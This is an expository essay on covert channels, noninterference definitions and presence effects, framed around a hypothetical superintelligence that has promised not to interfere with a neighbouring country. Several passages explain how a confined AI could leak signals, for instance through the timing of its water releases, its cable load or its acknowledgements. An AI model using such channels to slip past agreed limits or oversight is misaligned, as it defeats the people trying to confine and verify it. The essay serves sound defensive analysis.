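# Covert channels and influence through a superintelligence's mere presence

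## What influence without contact means

Influence without contact is the effect one party has on another even though they exchange no messages, keep to separate territory and have agreed to leave each other alone. Even if a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, promised to stay out of human affairs and kept its promise, people would still want to know how much it was shaping their lives.

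Suppose the AI runs factories and data centres on a desert plateau, and a self-governing country of ten million people lies across the border. The AI sends them nothing, never crosses the border, and has promised to leave them alone. The human domain is the people, territory and institutions that such a promise covers.

The country differs in several ways from what it would have been without the AI. Its river is a degree warmer because the plateau releases heat into it upstream. The undersea cable that both sides rent is slow on some nights. Copper costs more. A shipping company in a third country has changed its routes to serve the plateau, so the country's imports arrive later. Some people have stopped going to demonstrations because they know the AI could be watching from orbit. Parliament has shelved a mining bill for fear of how the AI might respond, and fewer students apply to study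 mathematics because they doubt that anyone will need mathematicians.

Most people would probably say that the AI has kept its promise. On the harshest reading it has not. That reading is strict noninterference: nothing the AI does may make any difference to what the human domain observes. The idea comes from computer security, where, in the wording of SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, no action by one domain may influence later outputs that the other sees. (The formal test deletes one party's actions from the record of events and checks whether the other party would notice.)

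### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists first met this difficulty on a much smaller scale. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives private data to a service, a program that someone else wrote and that may not be trustworthy. Wrong answers would show the customer that the service had done its job badly, but there would usually be no trace if it passed the data to the service's owner. The confinement problem is how to constrain an arbitrary program so that it cannot leak data in this way.

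Lampson's list of possible leaks starts with the obvious ones. The service can remember the data until its owner calls it, write the data to a file in the owner's directory, put it in a temporary file that the owner reads before it disappears, or send the owner a message. Less obviously, the service can encode data in the amount of the bill, which the owner has to receive. Restricting the form of the bill reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes much more drastic measures.

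A service can also leak information through file locks, since many systems refuse to let one program write to a file while another is reading it. The service opens a file or leaves it closed, and the owner learns one bit by trying to write to it and seeing whether an error appears. With two more files as clocks, one to mark "sent" and the other "received", the service can send the owner a stream of bits even though it only reads files.

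A service can send data to another program on the same machine by varying how much it computes and uses the disk, because the other program can observe the changes in its own speed. This channel is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code will get the data through with any nonzero effect on performance, however small. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) shows that this method still works on current hardware. A program on one graphics processor signalled to a program on another by copying data in bursts, which changed how long the second program waited for memory. It sent 512 random bits at 20 bits per second without an error, though repeat runs at that speed got 1% to 2% of the bits wrong.

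Lampson's first remedy was total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. He thought this "quite impractical", because even sharing a processor's time involves implicit requests to the supervisor, the part of the system that manages everything else. His next rule allowed such calls, provided that any called program the customer does not trust is also confined. To block leaks through the bill and the load on the system, he added masking. The customer decides beforehand what the service will feed into each channel, for instance by working out the bill from a published price list, and the supervisor enforces the decision by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk traffic. If masking is too inefficient, the customer can accept a limited amount of leakage. Masking needs a supervisor that controls the whole machine, and nobody would have that control over a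 planet that people share with a superintelligence.

Covert channels are also hard to find. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would identify every one in a system of even moderate complexity. Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* (1999) describes how he learned the same lesson. He had just proved mathematically that an experimental operating-system kernel obeyed the standard rules for what each program may read and write. Its designer then explained how a program handling secrets could signal to one without clearance by using up the disk quota. The proof was sound, but the rules did not cover a disk filling up.

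### Kinds of channel

A covert channel carries information although nobody meant it to, unlike an overt channel such as a letter, which exists for that purpose. Lampson used the term only for channels such as the load on the system and put shared storage in a separate category. Millen notes that later usage covers both.

In a storage channel, one party makes a lasting change that the other observes later. For example, if two neighbours share a parking space, the second can see from a full space that the first is at home. In a timing channel, one party alters how long things take for the other, as when somebody on the ninth floor holds the lift and everyone below waits. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, distinguishes the two for practical purposes but concedes that there is no fundamental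 distinction in theory. A timing channel also needs a clock that both parties can consult.

Channels also differ by intent. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) uses "covert channel" in the narrow sense, for a sender and receiver who collude, and "side channel" for a sender who unwittingly leaks information through normal operation, such as a company whose encryption program shares a cloud server with a spy. *Your Processor Leaks Information* (2016) treats the side channel as a special case of the covert channel. This broader usage is more convenient, and it also makes a useful bound easy to state. Colluding parties can exploit a mechanism better than a spy can exploit an uncooperative victim, so the rate they achieve is an upper limit on what the side channel can leak.

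The slow cable in the plateau case is a side channel if the AI is merely busy. The country's engineers have not agreed on a code with the AI, and they would learn much less about its workload than two colluding parties could send over the same cable. But the slowdown delays a hospital's scans whether or not anyone learns anything from it.

### From secrecy to influence

Almost all of this research is about keeping secrets, whereas a promise of noninterference is about not influencing others. The research is still relevant because a secret can leak from A to B only if something about A influences what B sees.

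Cohen (1977), in *Information Transmission in Computational Systems*, turned that into a definition. Take two states of a system that are identical except for the value of one object, *a*. Run the same sequence of operations, H, from each. If for some such pair the value of another object, *b*, comes out different, then *b* strongly depends on *a* over H:

there exist states σ₁ and σ₂, differing at *a* alone, such that H(σ₁).*b* ≠ H(σ₂).*b*

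Secrecy appears nowhere in the condition. It would serve equally well as a definition of influence.

In one of Cohen's small programs, *b* starts at 40 and is set to 60 if *a* is true. Anyone who sees *b* still at 40 can conclude that *a* is false, so leaving *b* unchanged conveys information because the program could have changed it. In another, the machine divides *a* by 20, drops the remainder and stores the result in *b*. If *a* can never exceed 7, the result is always 0, so variation in *a* never reaches *b*. Strict noninterference would impose this condition on the AI.

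Security engineers cared about influence because some systems protect the integrity of data, meaning that untrusted input must not affect trusted output. Gligor gives the example of an accounts program that prints cheques and contains hidden malicious code. An outsider with no authority over payments signals to that code through a covert channel, and the program prints cheques it should not. No secret leaks, so the harm comes entirely from what the outsider caused the program to do.

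*Quantification of Integrity* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2010) defines contamination as the flow of untrusted input into trusted output. Its formula for contamination is the formula for leakage, with "untrusted" in place of "secret" and "trusted" in place of "public". The parallel is incomplete because outside interference can also destroy information that should have got through, as jamming destroys a radio signal. Clarkson and Schneider call this suppression and found no counterpart to it in the theory of secrets.

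With that exception, the older work applies once its terms are renamed. Military systems distinguish a "high" user, who is cleared to see secrets, from a "low" user, who is not. Information may pass from low to high but not from high to low. Here the AI is the high user and the human domain is the low user, though "high" does not imply superior merit or authority. Because the rule restricts flow in only one direction, the AI remains free to watch the human domain.

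### Measuring a channel

How much influence gets through is a separate question from whether any does. The tools for it come from Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* of 1948. Let X be what the AI chooses and Y what the human domain observes. The entropy of X is the uncertainty about the choice before anyone has observed anything:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a foregone conclusion has 0. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after Y is known. The difference between them is the mutual information, the amount that the observation reveals about the choice:

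I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Shannon's own example has two symbols, 0 and 1, equally likely and sent at 1,000 per second. Noise flips one in a hundred. It is tempting to say that 990 bits per second get through, but the receiver does not know which ten are wrong. After seeing a 1, the receiver is 99% sure that the sender sent a 1, which leaves an uncertainty of

H(X|Y) = −(0.99 log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01) ≈ 0.081 bits

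per symbol, or 81 bits per second. The true rate is 1,000 − 81 = 919. If the noise flips half the symbols, the receiver still has 500 right in every 1,000 and has learned nothing, since tossing a coin would do as well.

Capacity is the most that a channel can carry:

C = max I(X;Y), taken over all probability distributions p(x) of the input

*Channel Capacity* (Roweis, 2005) explains that mutual information, I(X;Y), depends on the noise in the channel and on how often the sender uses each symbol. The calculation of capacity, C, holds the noise fixed and lets the symbol frequencies vary. In the plateau case, the cable and its other traffic determine the noise, and the AI determines the frequencies. If the AI keeps its use of the cable perfectly steady, I(X;Y) falls to zero, but C does not change. Capacity measures what the AI could convey if it chose to, so good behaviour does not reduce it.

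Shannon proved that a suitable code can transmit at any rate below a channel's capacity, C, with as few errors as one likes, and that no code can do so above it. Lampson's remark about tiny effects follows from this. Suppose the AI either runs a heavy job on a given night or doesn't, and an engineer who guesses which from the cable's speed is wrong 45% of the time. The capacity is then about 0.007 bits per night, or one bit every 138 nights, which is very little but enough for the AI to send any message if it can wait.

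Bits are an imperfect measure of influence. Mutual information is an average, and *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) notes that it suits a channel in repeated use better than an observer who gets a single look. For a single look, a better measure is how much the observation raises the chance of a correct guess, which goes from 50% to 99% in Shannon's example and from 50% to 55% for the engineer. The number of bits also doesn't reflect how much depends on them, since a single bit can decide whether a city evacuates.

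Mutual information can also miss influence in a subtler way, as an example from Clarkson and Schneider shows. An outcome depends on one bit from an untrusted party and one from a trusted party, each as random as a coin toss, and is 1 when the two bits differ. Someone who sees only the outcome learns nothing about the untrusted bit, so the mutual information between them is zero. Yet flipping the untrusted bit always flips the outcome. For someone who also knows the trusted bit, the mutual information is one full bit. Clarkson and Schneider therefore define contamination as mutual information given the trusted inputs. Similarly, a measurement of an AI's effect on a country has to account for the country's own inputs, or it may come out as zero even when the AI affects every result.

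### Signals and presence effects

Everything measured so far is a signal, which is influence that varies with what the AI chooses to do. The cable is slower on nights when the AI works, so people could in principle infer something about its choices from the speed.

The students who gave up mathematics were responding to the AI's existence, and would have given it up whatever the AI did that year. This is a presence effect, a difference between the human domain with the AI in existence and the human domain without it, which remains even if the AI never acts. A signal can be detected by changing the AI's behaviour, but that test misses a presence effect because the AI still exists throughout. Detecting a presence effect requires comparing the country with the same country in a world where nobody built the AI.

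Information theory can't capture that second comparison. Cohen observed that a variable known to have a particular constant value can transmit nothing, because it has no variety to pass on. Shannon made the same point with a machine that computes the digits of π. Its output is certain in advance, so its entropy is zero and it needs no channel. The AI's existence is a constant of this kind for everyone who lives alongside it, so its presence could cause people to abandon the universities while transmitting zero bits.

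Silence can be a signal or a presence effect. If the country sends out a distress call that the AI could answer but doesn't, the silence is a signal, for the same reason that *b* staying at 40 was informative. If everyone is already certain that the AI will never answer, they learn nothing from the silence, and anything they do differently because a silent superintelligence is nearby is a presence effect. Many real influences would combine the two. When the price of copper jumps in the week that the AI buys, the jump is a signal. Traders may also hold extra stock all year because a buyer of that size exists and might enter the market, which would raise the price even if the AI never bought any.

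## How noninterference is defined, and what the definition leaves out

Two computer scientists at SRI, Goguen and Meseguer, defined noninterference in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), and later work builds on their definition. They described a system as a state machine whose users issue commands. One function gives the next state, based on the current state, the command and the user who issued it. Another gives what each user sees in each state. The model covers manual systems as well as computers, which makes it more plausible to apply it to a country.

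A history, w, is a list of who issued which command, in order, from a fixed starting state. To purge it, strike out every command that the AI issued and leave the rest as they were. Write view(w, u) for what person u sees once the machine has run through w. The AI does not interfere with the human domain if

view(w, u) = view(purge(w), u)

for every possible history w and every person u in the human domain.

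Goguen and Meseguer called a group of users "invisible" if it passes this test against everyone else, and "isolated" if everyone else also passes the test against the group. The AI on the plateau has promised to be invisible, but not isolated.

### A lamp and two switches

Suppose a person and an AI each have a switch, and a lamp in the person's room is initially off. In the first version of this machine, both switches are wired to the lamp, and pressing either one flips the lamp on or off. In the second version, the AI's switch is wired to an indicator light in its own room instead.

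Suppose the AI presses its switch and then the person presses theirs. On the first machine, the lamp comes on and goes off again. If we purge the AI's press, only the person's press remains and the lamp ends up on. The two views differ, so the AI interferes. On the second machine, the lamp ends up on either way. Purging the AI's presses doesn't change the lamp in any other history either, because the lamp shows only whether the person has pressed an odd number of times.

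The definition requires the lamp to be unaffected in "every possible history". If the AI on the first machine presses its switch twice in a row, the lamp ends up just as it would have without the AI, so that history meets the requirement. The machine still fails because other histories don't, and it fails even if the AI never touches its switch. Noninterference in this sense is a property of the wiring, much as capacity is a property of a channel, so it doesn't depend on how the AI behaves. A proof can take account of the AI's promise not to press only if the model leaves "press" off the list of things the AI can do, and the proof then applies to the real machine only if the AI keeps that promise.

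### Proof by unwinding

Even the lamp has infinitely many histories, so nobody can check them one at a time. The standard way round this is called unwinding, and Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives a clear version of it. Sort the machine's states into groups that look alike to the person, and write s ~ t when states s and t are in the same group. Any grouping will do if it meets three conditions:

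1. Output consistency: if s ~ t, the person sees the same thing in both.
2. Step consistency: if s ~ t and the same action happens in both, the resulting states also look alike.
3. Local respect: if the AI acts in state s, the state that results looks like s.

We can compare two runs that start from the same state, one with the full history and one with the purged history. When the next action is the person's, both runs perform it, and step consistency keeps their states looking alike to the person. When it is the AI's, only the full run performs it. By local respect, its new state looks like its old one, which already looked like the purged run's state. The two runs therefore keep looking alike however long the history is, and by output consistency the person never sees a difference. Checking single steps is thus enough to prove a claim about infinitely many histories.

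The second lamp machine has four states, since the lamp and the indicator can each be on or off. Grouping the states by the lamp alone meets all three conditions. The same grouping fails local respect on the first machine, because the AI's press turns the lamp on.

Step consistency is there for influence that shows up late. Suppose the AI's switch silently disconnects the person's. Nothing visible happens when the AI presses it, so a grouping by the lamp alone passes on local respect. But the person's next press lights the lamp in one state and does nothing in another that looked the same. Lampson's file locks worked like this, since the owner noticed nothing until trying to write. Sorting the states more finely, by whether the person's switch still works, only moves the failure back to local respect. Rushby proved that for one-way rules of this kind every secure machine has some grouping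 that works, so if there is none, the machine does interfere. (His main aim was to extend the method to systems where influence may pass only through an approved intermediary.)

### Chance and unspecified behaviour

The lamp is deterministic, meaning the same history always leads to the same view. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* (1990) lists determinism among the assumptions on which the 1982 definition depends. A country isn't deterministic. If the same year could happen twice with the AI doing exactly the same things, the harvests and elections might still come out differently, so simply comparing two runs would attribute to the AI differences that were due to chance.

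An extension called Generalized Noninterference allows for chance by requiring only that whatever the low user observes would still be possible if somebody deleted the high user's inputs or inserted others. McLean gave an example of how little this guarantees, in which a command prints either something the high user typed earlier or a random string of characters. Any string could have been the random one, so the system passes. But anyone who runs the command a few times will probably notice the same string recurring, so the definition has to compare probabilities rather than possibilities.

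Another problem is that a specification can satisfy noninterference but leave enough behaviour open for a program that meets it to leak a secret. *Whither Programs as Specifications* (2019) describes a machine with one secret bit and one public bit. The secret bit never changes, and the public bit may finish as 0 or 1 whatever the two bits were at the start. Together, the eight permitted behaviours satisfy the "possible" version of noninterference. But a programmer who builds the machine may use only some of them, and can keep just the four in which the public bit finishes equal to the secret one. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) makes the same point with a program that prints "true" or "false" at random, which a programmer can turn into one that prints the secret without breaking the specification. The proofs for the operating-system kernels seL4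 and CertiKOS avoid the problem by not accepting the random program as secure.

A treaty could have the same loophole. Suppose it lets the AI release its cooling water into the river at any hour. The text doesn't make the hour depend on what the AI wants, but the AI chooses the hour, and over enough days it could use those choices to spell out a message. To close the loophole the way the kernel proofs do, the treaty would have to specify the hour.

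McLean concluded that, in a probabilistic system, interference requires a causal dependency as well as a statistical one. He showed that it is too strict to require what the low user sees to be statistically independent of what the high side did just before. Suppose a system guards against crashes by recording each value in a secret audit file before writing it to the public file. The secret file then predicts the public one perfectly, but nothing has leaked, because both values come from the low user who asked for the write.

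His own condition, the Flow Model, is that

p(Lₜ | past H, past L) = p(Lₜ | past L)

where Lₜ is the public state at time t and "past H" and "past L" are the full secret and public histories before it. Once you know the whole public past, the secret past must not improve your prediction. McLean thought that this could arguably handle the audit file, but left open whether it would cope with more elaborate cases, since it assumes that the two histories cover everything relevant.

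On the plateau they probably wouldn't. Suppose the AI's satellites spot a storm a day early, so it shuts down its furnaces, and the next day the country's ferries stay in port. The condition fails because the shutdown predicts that the ferries will stay in port better than anything in the country's own records does. But the AI had no effect on the ferries. The storm, which is missing from both histories, caused the shutdown and kept the ferries in port.

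Engineers haven't settled on one definition of noninterference even for computers. In *Noninterference specifications for secure systems*, Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues compared the specifications behind a range of formally verified systems and found that they differed, often in small ways that make it harder to say what each proof guarantees.

### Boundaries as Markov blankets

All these definitions start from a list of users, so somebody has already decided where the AI stops and the human domain begins. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch tries to define that line mathematically for any living system, from a cell to a nation. He splits the state of the world at each moment into four parts. The viscera, V, are the inside of the system. The active boundary, A, is the part of its edge that the inside mainly controls, such as its actions. The passive boundary,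 P, is the part that the outside mainly controls, such as its perceptions. The environment, E, is everything else.

For the country, V would include what goes on in homes, ministries and people's heads. The country's exports and broadcasts belong to A, and the customs posts, radar stations and newsrooms where outside events register belong to P. The plateau is in E.

Ideally, E would affect V only by way of P, and V would affect E only by way of A. Statisticians use the term Markov blanket for a set of variables that separates two others in this way, so that anyone who knows the blanket learns nothing more about the inside from the outside. Critch calls a boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is directed because A carries influence outward and P carries it inward, and approximate because real boundaries leak. His measure of the inward leak is infiltration:

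Infil = Aggₜ I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

The term I( … ) is conditional mutual information. Infiltration is the number of bits that learning the state of the rest of the world adds to someone's knowledge of what the country will be like and do a moment later, if they already know its inside, actions and perceptions. Agg combines the moments into one figure, such as the average or the maximum. The choice matters because an average over a century could hide a disastrous leak on a single night. A matching formula for the outward leak, exfiltration, measures how much the viscera reveal about the next state of P and E.

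Infiltration is much more permissive than the purge test. Suppose the AI broadcasts speeches that the country's own radio stations pick up, and half the voters change their minds. Infiltration is zero because the influence came in through the passive boundary, but the purge test fails because deleting the broadcasts changes what those voters think. A chemical that seeps in through an unmonitored aquifer would count under both. Critch is deliberately lenient because living things often open their boundaries to one another. When one paramecium lets in another's DNA, he doesn't regard it as a violation as long as the exchange follows the recipient's own way of making decisions.

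His formula also covers the storm, because V, A, P and E together contain everything in the world. But nobody could ever measure such a state, and the formula groups the AI with the weather and every foreign government. Replacing E with only the AI's part of the environment could isolate the AI's share, but the formula would then leave out the storm again.

A dispute followed over whether Markov blankets can describe boundaries at all. In *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, Abram Demski argued that they cannot follow things that move, and credited the argument to Sam Eisenstat. Suppose each variable in the model describes one small region of space at one moment, and a fishing boat will go north if the radio reports cod there and south otherwise. A blanket is a fixed set of variables. If it covers both routes, it includes a lot of empty sea, but if it covers only the water where the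 boat is certain to be, the boat leaves it at the first turn. Learning later which way the boat went doesn't help, because a blanket describes the model before anyone knows the values of its variables. The modeller could instead give the boat a variable of its own that follows it, but that requires knowing in advance which parts of the world are the boat, and the purpose of using a blanket was to find that out.

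John Wentworth replied that Demski had considered only blankets that are cuts through a graph. More generally, a blanket can be any variable that makes the inside independent of the outside, including a complicated function of the underlying physics, such as the temperature of the hull wherever the hull is. Demski then added a note to his post saying that his argument had unnecessarily assumed that the blanket must fit neatly onto a causal model. He still worried that a blanket without a causal model might lose its causal properties, including the difference between input and output. Wentworth agreed that the simplest version of the idea lacks an account of where the agent is.

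A country stays where it is, apart from its ships and travellers, so the original objection has little force here. Demski's remaining worry is more serious. Without a causal model, infiltration is only a sophisticated kind of correlation, and McLean's audit file showed the problem with relying on correlation.

### What purging leaves in place

The person might never turn on the second lamp, the one the AI's switch doesn't reach, because they know that an AI lives next door and are afraid the light will annoy it. In the full history, the AI then presses its switch five times and the person does nothing. The purged history is empty. The lamp is dark in both, so the machine passes.

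Purging removes the AI's actions from a history but not the AI itself. The second run has the same users and the same starting state, including a person who knows the AI is there. If the AI never acts, there is nothing to purge, so the two runs are identical. The AI could still fail the test, which also covers histories in which it acts. But this kind of comparison can't measure how much people have rearranged their lives around the AI's existence, because the AI exists in both runs.

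Goguen and Meseguer said that users might learn things from outside the system and that they did not try to describe this. McLean came closer to the problem in a footnote about leaks through the mere existence of secret files. He proposed treating the list of their names as another secret value. That works because the list changes as files are created and deleted while the system runs. In the plateau case, the AI exists throughout every history, so its existence never varies. Infiltration has the same gap, because a feature of the environment that never varies can't add to anyone's knowledge.

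Purging detects the AI's steady action but not its steady existence. Suppose the AI's releases from the plateau warm the river by exactly one degree every day. People downstream learn nothing new from the temperature, but the river would be a degree cooler if those releases were deleted from the history.

Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, measured this gap between information and causation in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and update according to their own state and those of their two neighbours. Under the rule they studied, large areas settle into a pattern that repeats every four steps. A cell's own past there is enough to predict its next state, so its neighbour adds almost no information. Yet forcing the neighbour to a different value would change the cell. Across the whole automaton, one cell's state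 added an average of 0.080 bits to the prediction of the next cell along, while the measure based on forced changes came to 0.523 bits.

Purging is a forced change of this kind, applied to what the AI does. A presence effect calls for a forced change to whether the AI exists. The example of the mathematics students shows the difference in numbers, though the figures are invented. Without the AI, 40% of students would train as mathematicians. With it, 30% do, and the figure is the same whether the AI is busy, idle or broadcasting proofs. Let X be what the AI chooses to do and Y whether a given student trains. The uncertainty about Y is

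H(Y) = −(0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.7 log₂ 0.7) ≈ 0.881 bits

Learning X leaves the probability at 30%, so H(Y|X) is also 0.881 and

I(X;Y) = 0.881 − 0.881 = 0

The channel capacity is also zero, because whatever the AI chose to do would make no difference to the students. By every measure of signalling, the AI has not interfered with them.

The standard measure of causal effect gives a different answer. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, set out the formula for the average causal effect, which uses the notation do( ) for setting a variable by intervention as opposed to merely observing it. Let Z be 1 if the AI exists and 0 if it does not. Then

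P(Y=1 | do(Z=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(Z=0)) = 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10

The AI's existence has cost the country 10 percentage points, or 100 mathematicians for every 1,000 students.

Information theory does not capture this because Z is a known constant. If a coin toss had decided whether anyone built the AI, each student's choice would carry about 0.008 bits of information about the toss. Janzing and colleagues prefer mutual information to capacity as a measure of influence, partly because the effects of values that are rare in the data are hard to estimate. A presence effect is an extreme case because the value "no AI" never occurs in the data. No one could get the 40% in the example by observing the country as it is.

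Large effects on individuals can also cancel out in an average. Suppose the AI puts 10% of students off mathematics and inspires another 10% to take it up. The average causal effect is then zero, although a fifth of the students have different careers than they would have had without the AI.

### Comparing the country with and without the AI

So a full account of influence needs a second test, which compares the human domain in a world with the AI and in a world without it. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, designed such a test for a different purpose, to give an AI a goal that would keep it from changing the world very much. In their scheme the signal that turns the AI on passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then has two possible worlds to compare, one where it came on and one where it did not. Its penalty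 is the largest difference between them:

R = max | P(F | on) − P(F | off) |

Here F stands for a long list of facts about the world, perhaps billions of them, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, and the maximum is over all the values they could take. The formula compares probabilities because the AI's existence will change almost everything in some trivial way. In one of the paper's examples, an AI makes breakfast for a fickle voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and, partly as a result, chooses the other candidate, who wins. The paper doesn't count this as high impact, because many small things could have swung such an election and nobody could have predicted the result from the AI being on.

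Armstrong and Levinstein also noticed the presence effect, and proposed removing it by sealing the AI in a box so that people could not tell whether it was on. Any visible impact would then come from the AI's decisions rather than its "mere existence". This would make people's knowledge the same in both worlds, but it does not help with a superintelligence that everyone already knows about.

For the human domain the strict version of the second test would be that

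P(Y | do(Z=1)) = P(Y | do(Z=0))

for everything, Y, that people there do or observe. The students fail it by 10 points. Whether a real superintelligence would discourage anyone from studying is an empirical question, and the formula only specifies what to compare.

It also requires deciding what "without the AI" means. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews three baselines: the world as it was when the AI started, the world as it would be if the AI had never acted, and the world as it would become if the AI did nothing from now on. The paper groups "never acted" with "never turned on", which makes little difference if the concern is what an AI does. The difference is crucial for presence effects, because a comparison with an AI that exists but does nothing only repeats the purge test.

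To continue with invented figures, suppose that 45% of students trained as mathematicians in the year before the AI arrived, and that the share would have fallen to 40% by now without it. If the AI vanished tonight, the share might recover only to 33%, because most of today's students have already dropped the subject at school. Today's share is 30%, so the loss attributed to the AI's presence is 15, 10 or 3 points, depending on the baseline.

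*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) warns that a badly chosen baseline can give an AI bad incentives, and the example of the students shows this too. If the baseline is the world before the AI arrived, the AI would have to reverse a decline it didn't cause. If the baseline is the world in which nobody built the AI, it would have to coax a tenth of all students back into mathematics, interfering with the country to cancel out its own presence.

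## Signals through timing and shared resources

When two parties share a finite resource, such as an undersea cable, each party's use affects how much the other can get and how quickly, and these effects can carry information between them. Computer scientists have mostly studied such channels inside single machines, where they can measure a channel exactly and sometimes prove that it has been removed.

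The simplest case is the one that Millen's proof missed, a disk that two programs share. On some days the high program fills the disk, and on others it leaves one block free. Each day the low program tries to save a one-block file, then deletes it. The save fails if the disk is full, so the low program learns one bit each day. Both programs are allowed to use the disk, and neither opens the other's files. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, class this as a storage channel because the low program gets different responses but always waits the same time for them.

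The amount of information leaked depends on what the low program can see. A disk-full error gives it one bit per attempt. If the system also displays the free space on a disk of 1,000 blocks, the high program can choose among 1,001 levels, and each reading carries up to log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits. If the disk is too large for the two programs to fill, the error never appears, but the display still leaks information.

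### The acknowledgement problem

Rules that let information pass only from low to high cause problems when the sender needs to know that a message has arrived. Moskowitz and Kang's example is a payroll system in which hours worked are low data and pay is high data. A low program asks a high one to calculate the week's pay, then resets the hours to zero. If it resets them too early, the high program calculates the pay from zero hours. An ordinary system avoids this by having the high program send a message when it has finished. But the high program controls when it sends that message, so malicious code inside it could encode salaries in the delays.

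Other researchers had proposed a filter between the two programs that immediately returns an empty reply, whatever the high program is doing. The low program then resets the hours, and the system keeps the old figures for the high program to read later. This closes the channel, but Moskowitz and Kang found it unreliable. The low program gets the same reply whether or not its request arrived. The system also has to delete old figures eventually to free up space, and it can't wait until the high program has read them, because the timing of the deletion would then depend on the high program. Somebody could therefore go unpaid without any sign of it on the low side.

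*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992) describes a partial remedy in which the high side reserves enough space for every message the low side could ever send. The high side then always has room, so an automatic "accepted" reveals nothing. Proctor and Neumann doubted that this was practical, because so much space would stand empty.

The country would need something similar if it wanted to warn the AI that a dead satellite was about to hit the plateau. It could set up a mailbox at the border that is too large to fill and that confirms each message exactly ten seconds after storing it. Officials would know that the warning was in the mailbox, but not whether the AI had read it. Any arrangement that let them find out would also let the AI send signals by choosing when, or whether, to confirm that it had read the warning.

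Adding noise is another option. Moskowitz and Kang worked out what it costs in a database where an update goes through only if every user with a copy accepts it. A high user can signal to a low one by vetoing its updates or letting them through. Other people's vetoes blur the signal, so the system could weaken it further by adding random vetoes of its own, but honest users would then have to keep trying. If 15 users vote and each vetoes with probability *p*, an honest update needs on average

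1 / (1 − *p*)¹⁵

attempts. With *p* at 10%, the capacity of the covert channel falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15, and an honest update takes about 5 attempts. At 30% the capacity is about 0.005 bits and an honest update takes about 211.

Moskowitz and Kang preferred a compromise called the pump, a buffer that stores each message from the low side and sends the acknowledgement itself. It delays acknowledgements by random amounts whose average follows the high side's recent response times. The low side can no longer detect one slow response, but it can still detect a lasting slowdown. They described the pump as only "quasi-secure" and argued that many practical high-assurance systems can never eliminate covert channels.

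### Static, delayed and manual allocation

Proctor and Neumann disputed that covert channels were inevitable. They traced many of them to dynamic allocation, the usual practice of giving a resource to whoever needs it at the moment. Each user's share then depends on everyone's demand, which makes dynamic allocation efficient but also lets information leak between users. They described three less efficient alternatives that don't leak: static, delayed and manual allocation.

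Their main example was processor time, but the methods apply equally to electricity. Suppose the country and the plateau each need up to 10 gigawatts, but rarely at the same time, so 14 gigawatts of shared capacity is almost always enough. With dynamic allocation, the AI's demand occasionally causes a shortage in the country.

Static allocation gives each side a fixed share that the other can never use. With the existing power stations, each side would get 7 gigawatts, and people could lose power on a cold evening while the AI's generators stood idle. Covering both peaks with fixed shares would take 20 gigawatts. Sharing 20 gigawatts dynamically would also prevent shortages, but as Proctor and Neumann pointed out, a pool so large that nobody can exhaust it is no more efficient than fixed shares.

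Delayed allocation lets the AI borrow whatever power the country isn't using, as long as the country can always take it back. People must not be able to tell whether the power they switch on was idle or on loan to the AI, so both have to arrive equally fast. If a furnace on the plateau takes ten seconds to shut down, every kettle in the country has to start ten seconds late, even when there is plenty of idle power. The country can't borrow from the AI, because the amount on offer would reveal how much the AI was using.

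Manual allocation lets people change the shares, but only using information that the high side's programs can't influence. For processor time, Proctor and Neumann suggested counting how many users had logged in at each level, provided that malicious programs couldn't fake a login. For electricity, an energy board could set the two shares each month using the weather forecast. If it used the AI's requests instead, the AI could signal through them.

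Delayed allocation can be nearly as efficient as dynamic allocation in good conditions, but less efficient than fixed shares in bad ones. Proctor and Neumann also doubted that anyone could apply these methods to every resource inside a practical general-purpose processor. They recommended giving each security level its own processors and sharing only simpler devices, including a special disk drive that nobody had yet tried to build.

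The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they start from different requirements. Moskowitz and Kang required speed and reliability, and found that some leakage had to remain. Proctor and Neumann required that nothing leak, and were willing to give up some speed and have people do by hand some of what computers had done automatically. An AI and a country would face the same choice for each resource they shared.

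### What the seL4 proof covers

Storage channels can be completely eliminated in at least one real system, the operating-system kernel seL4, which consists of 8,830 lines of C. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved that programs in separate partitions of a machine running the kernel can't pass information through storage channels unless the policy allows it, and a computer checked the proof. Their version of the kernel relies on static allocation. Each partition runs for a fixed slice of time in a fixed order, so how busy the partitions are doesn't affect which one runs next.

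Trying to prove this exposed channels that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel destroys an object when the last reference to it is deleted, so the effect of one partition deleting its reference depends on whether another partition still has one. The team closed this channel by requiring a spare copy of every such reference to be kept where no partition can reach it, so that no partition ever deletes the last one. They also had to ban the interrupts that devices use to signal the processor, so programs must repeatedly check the devices instead.

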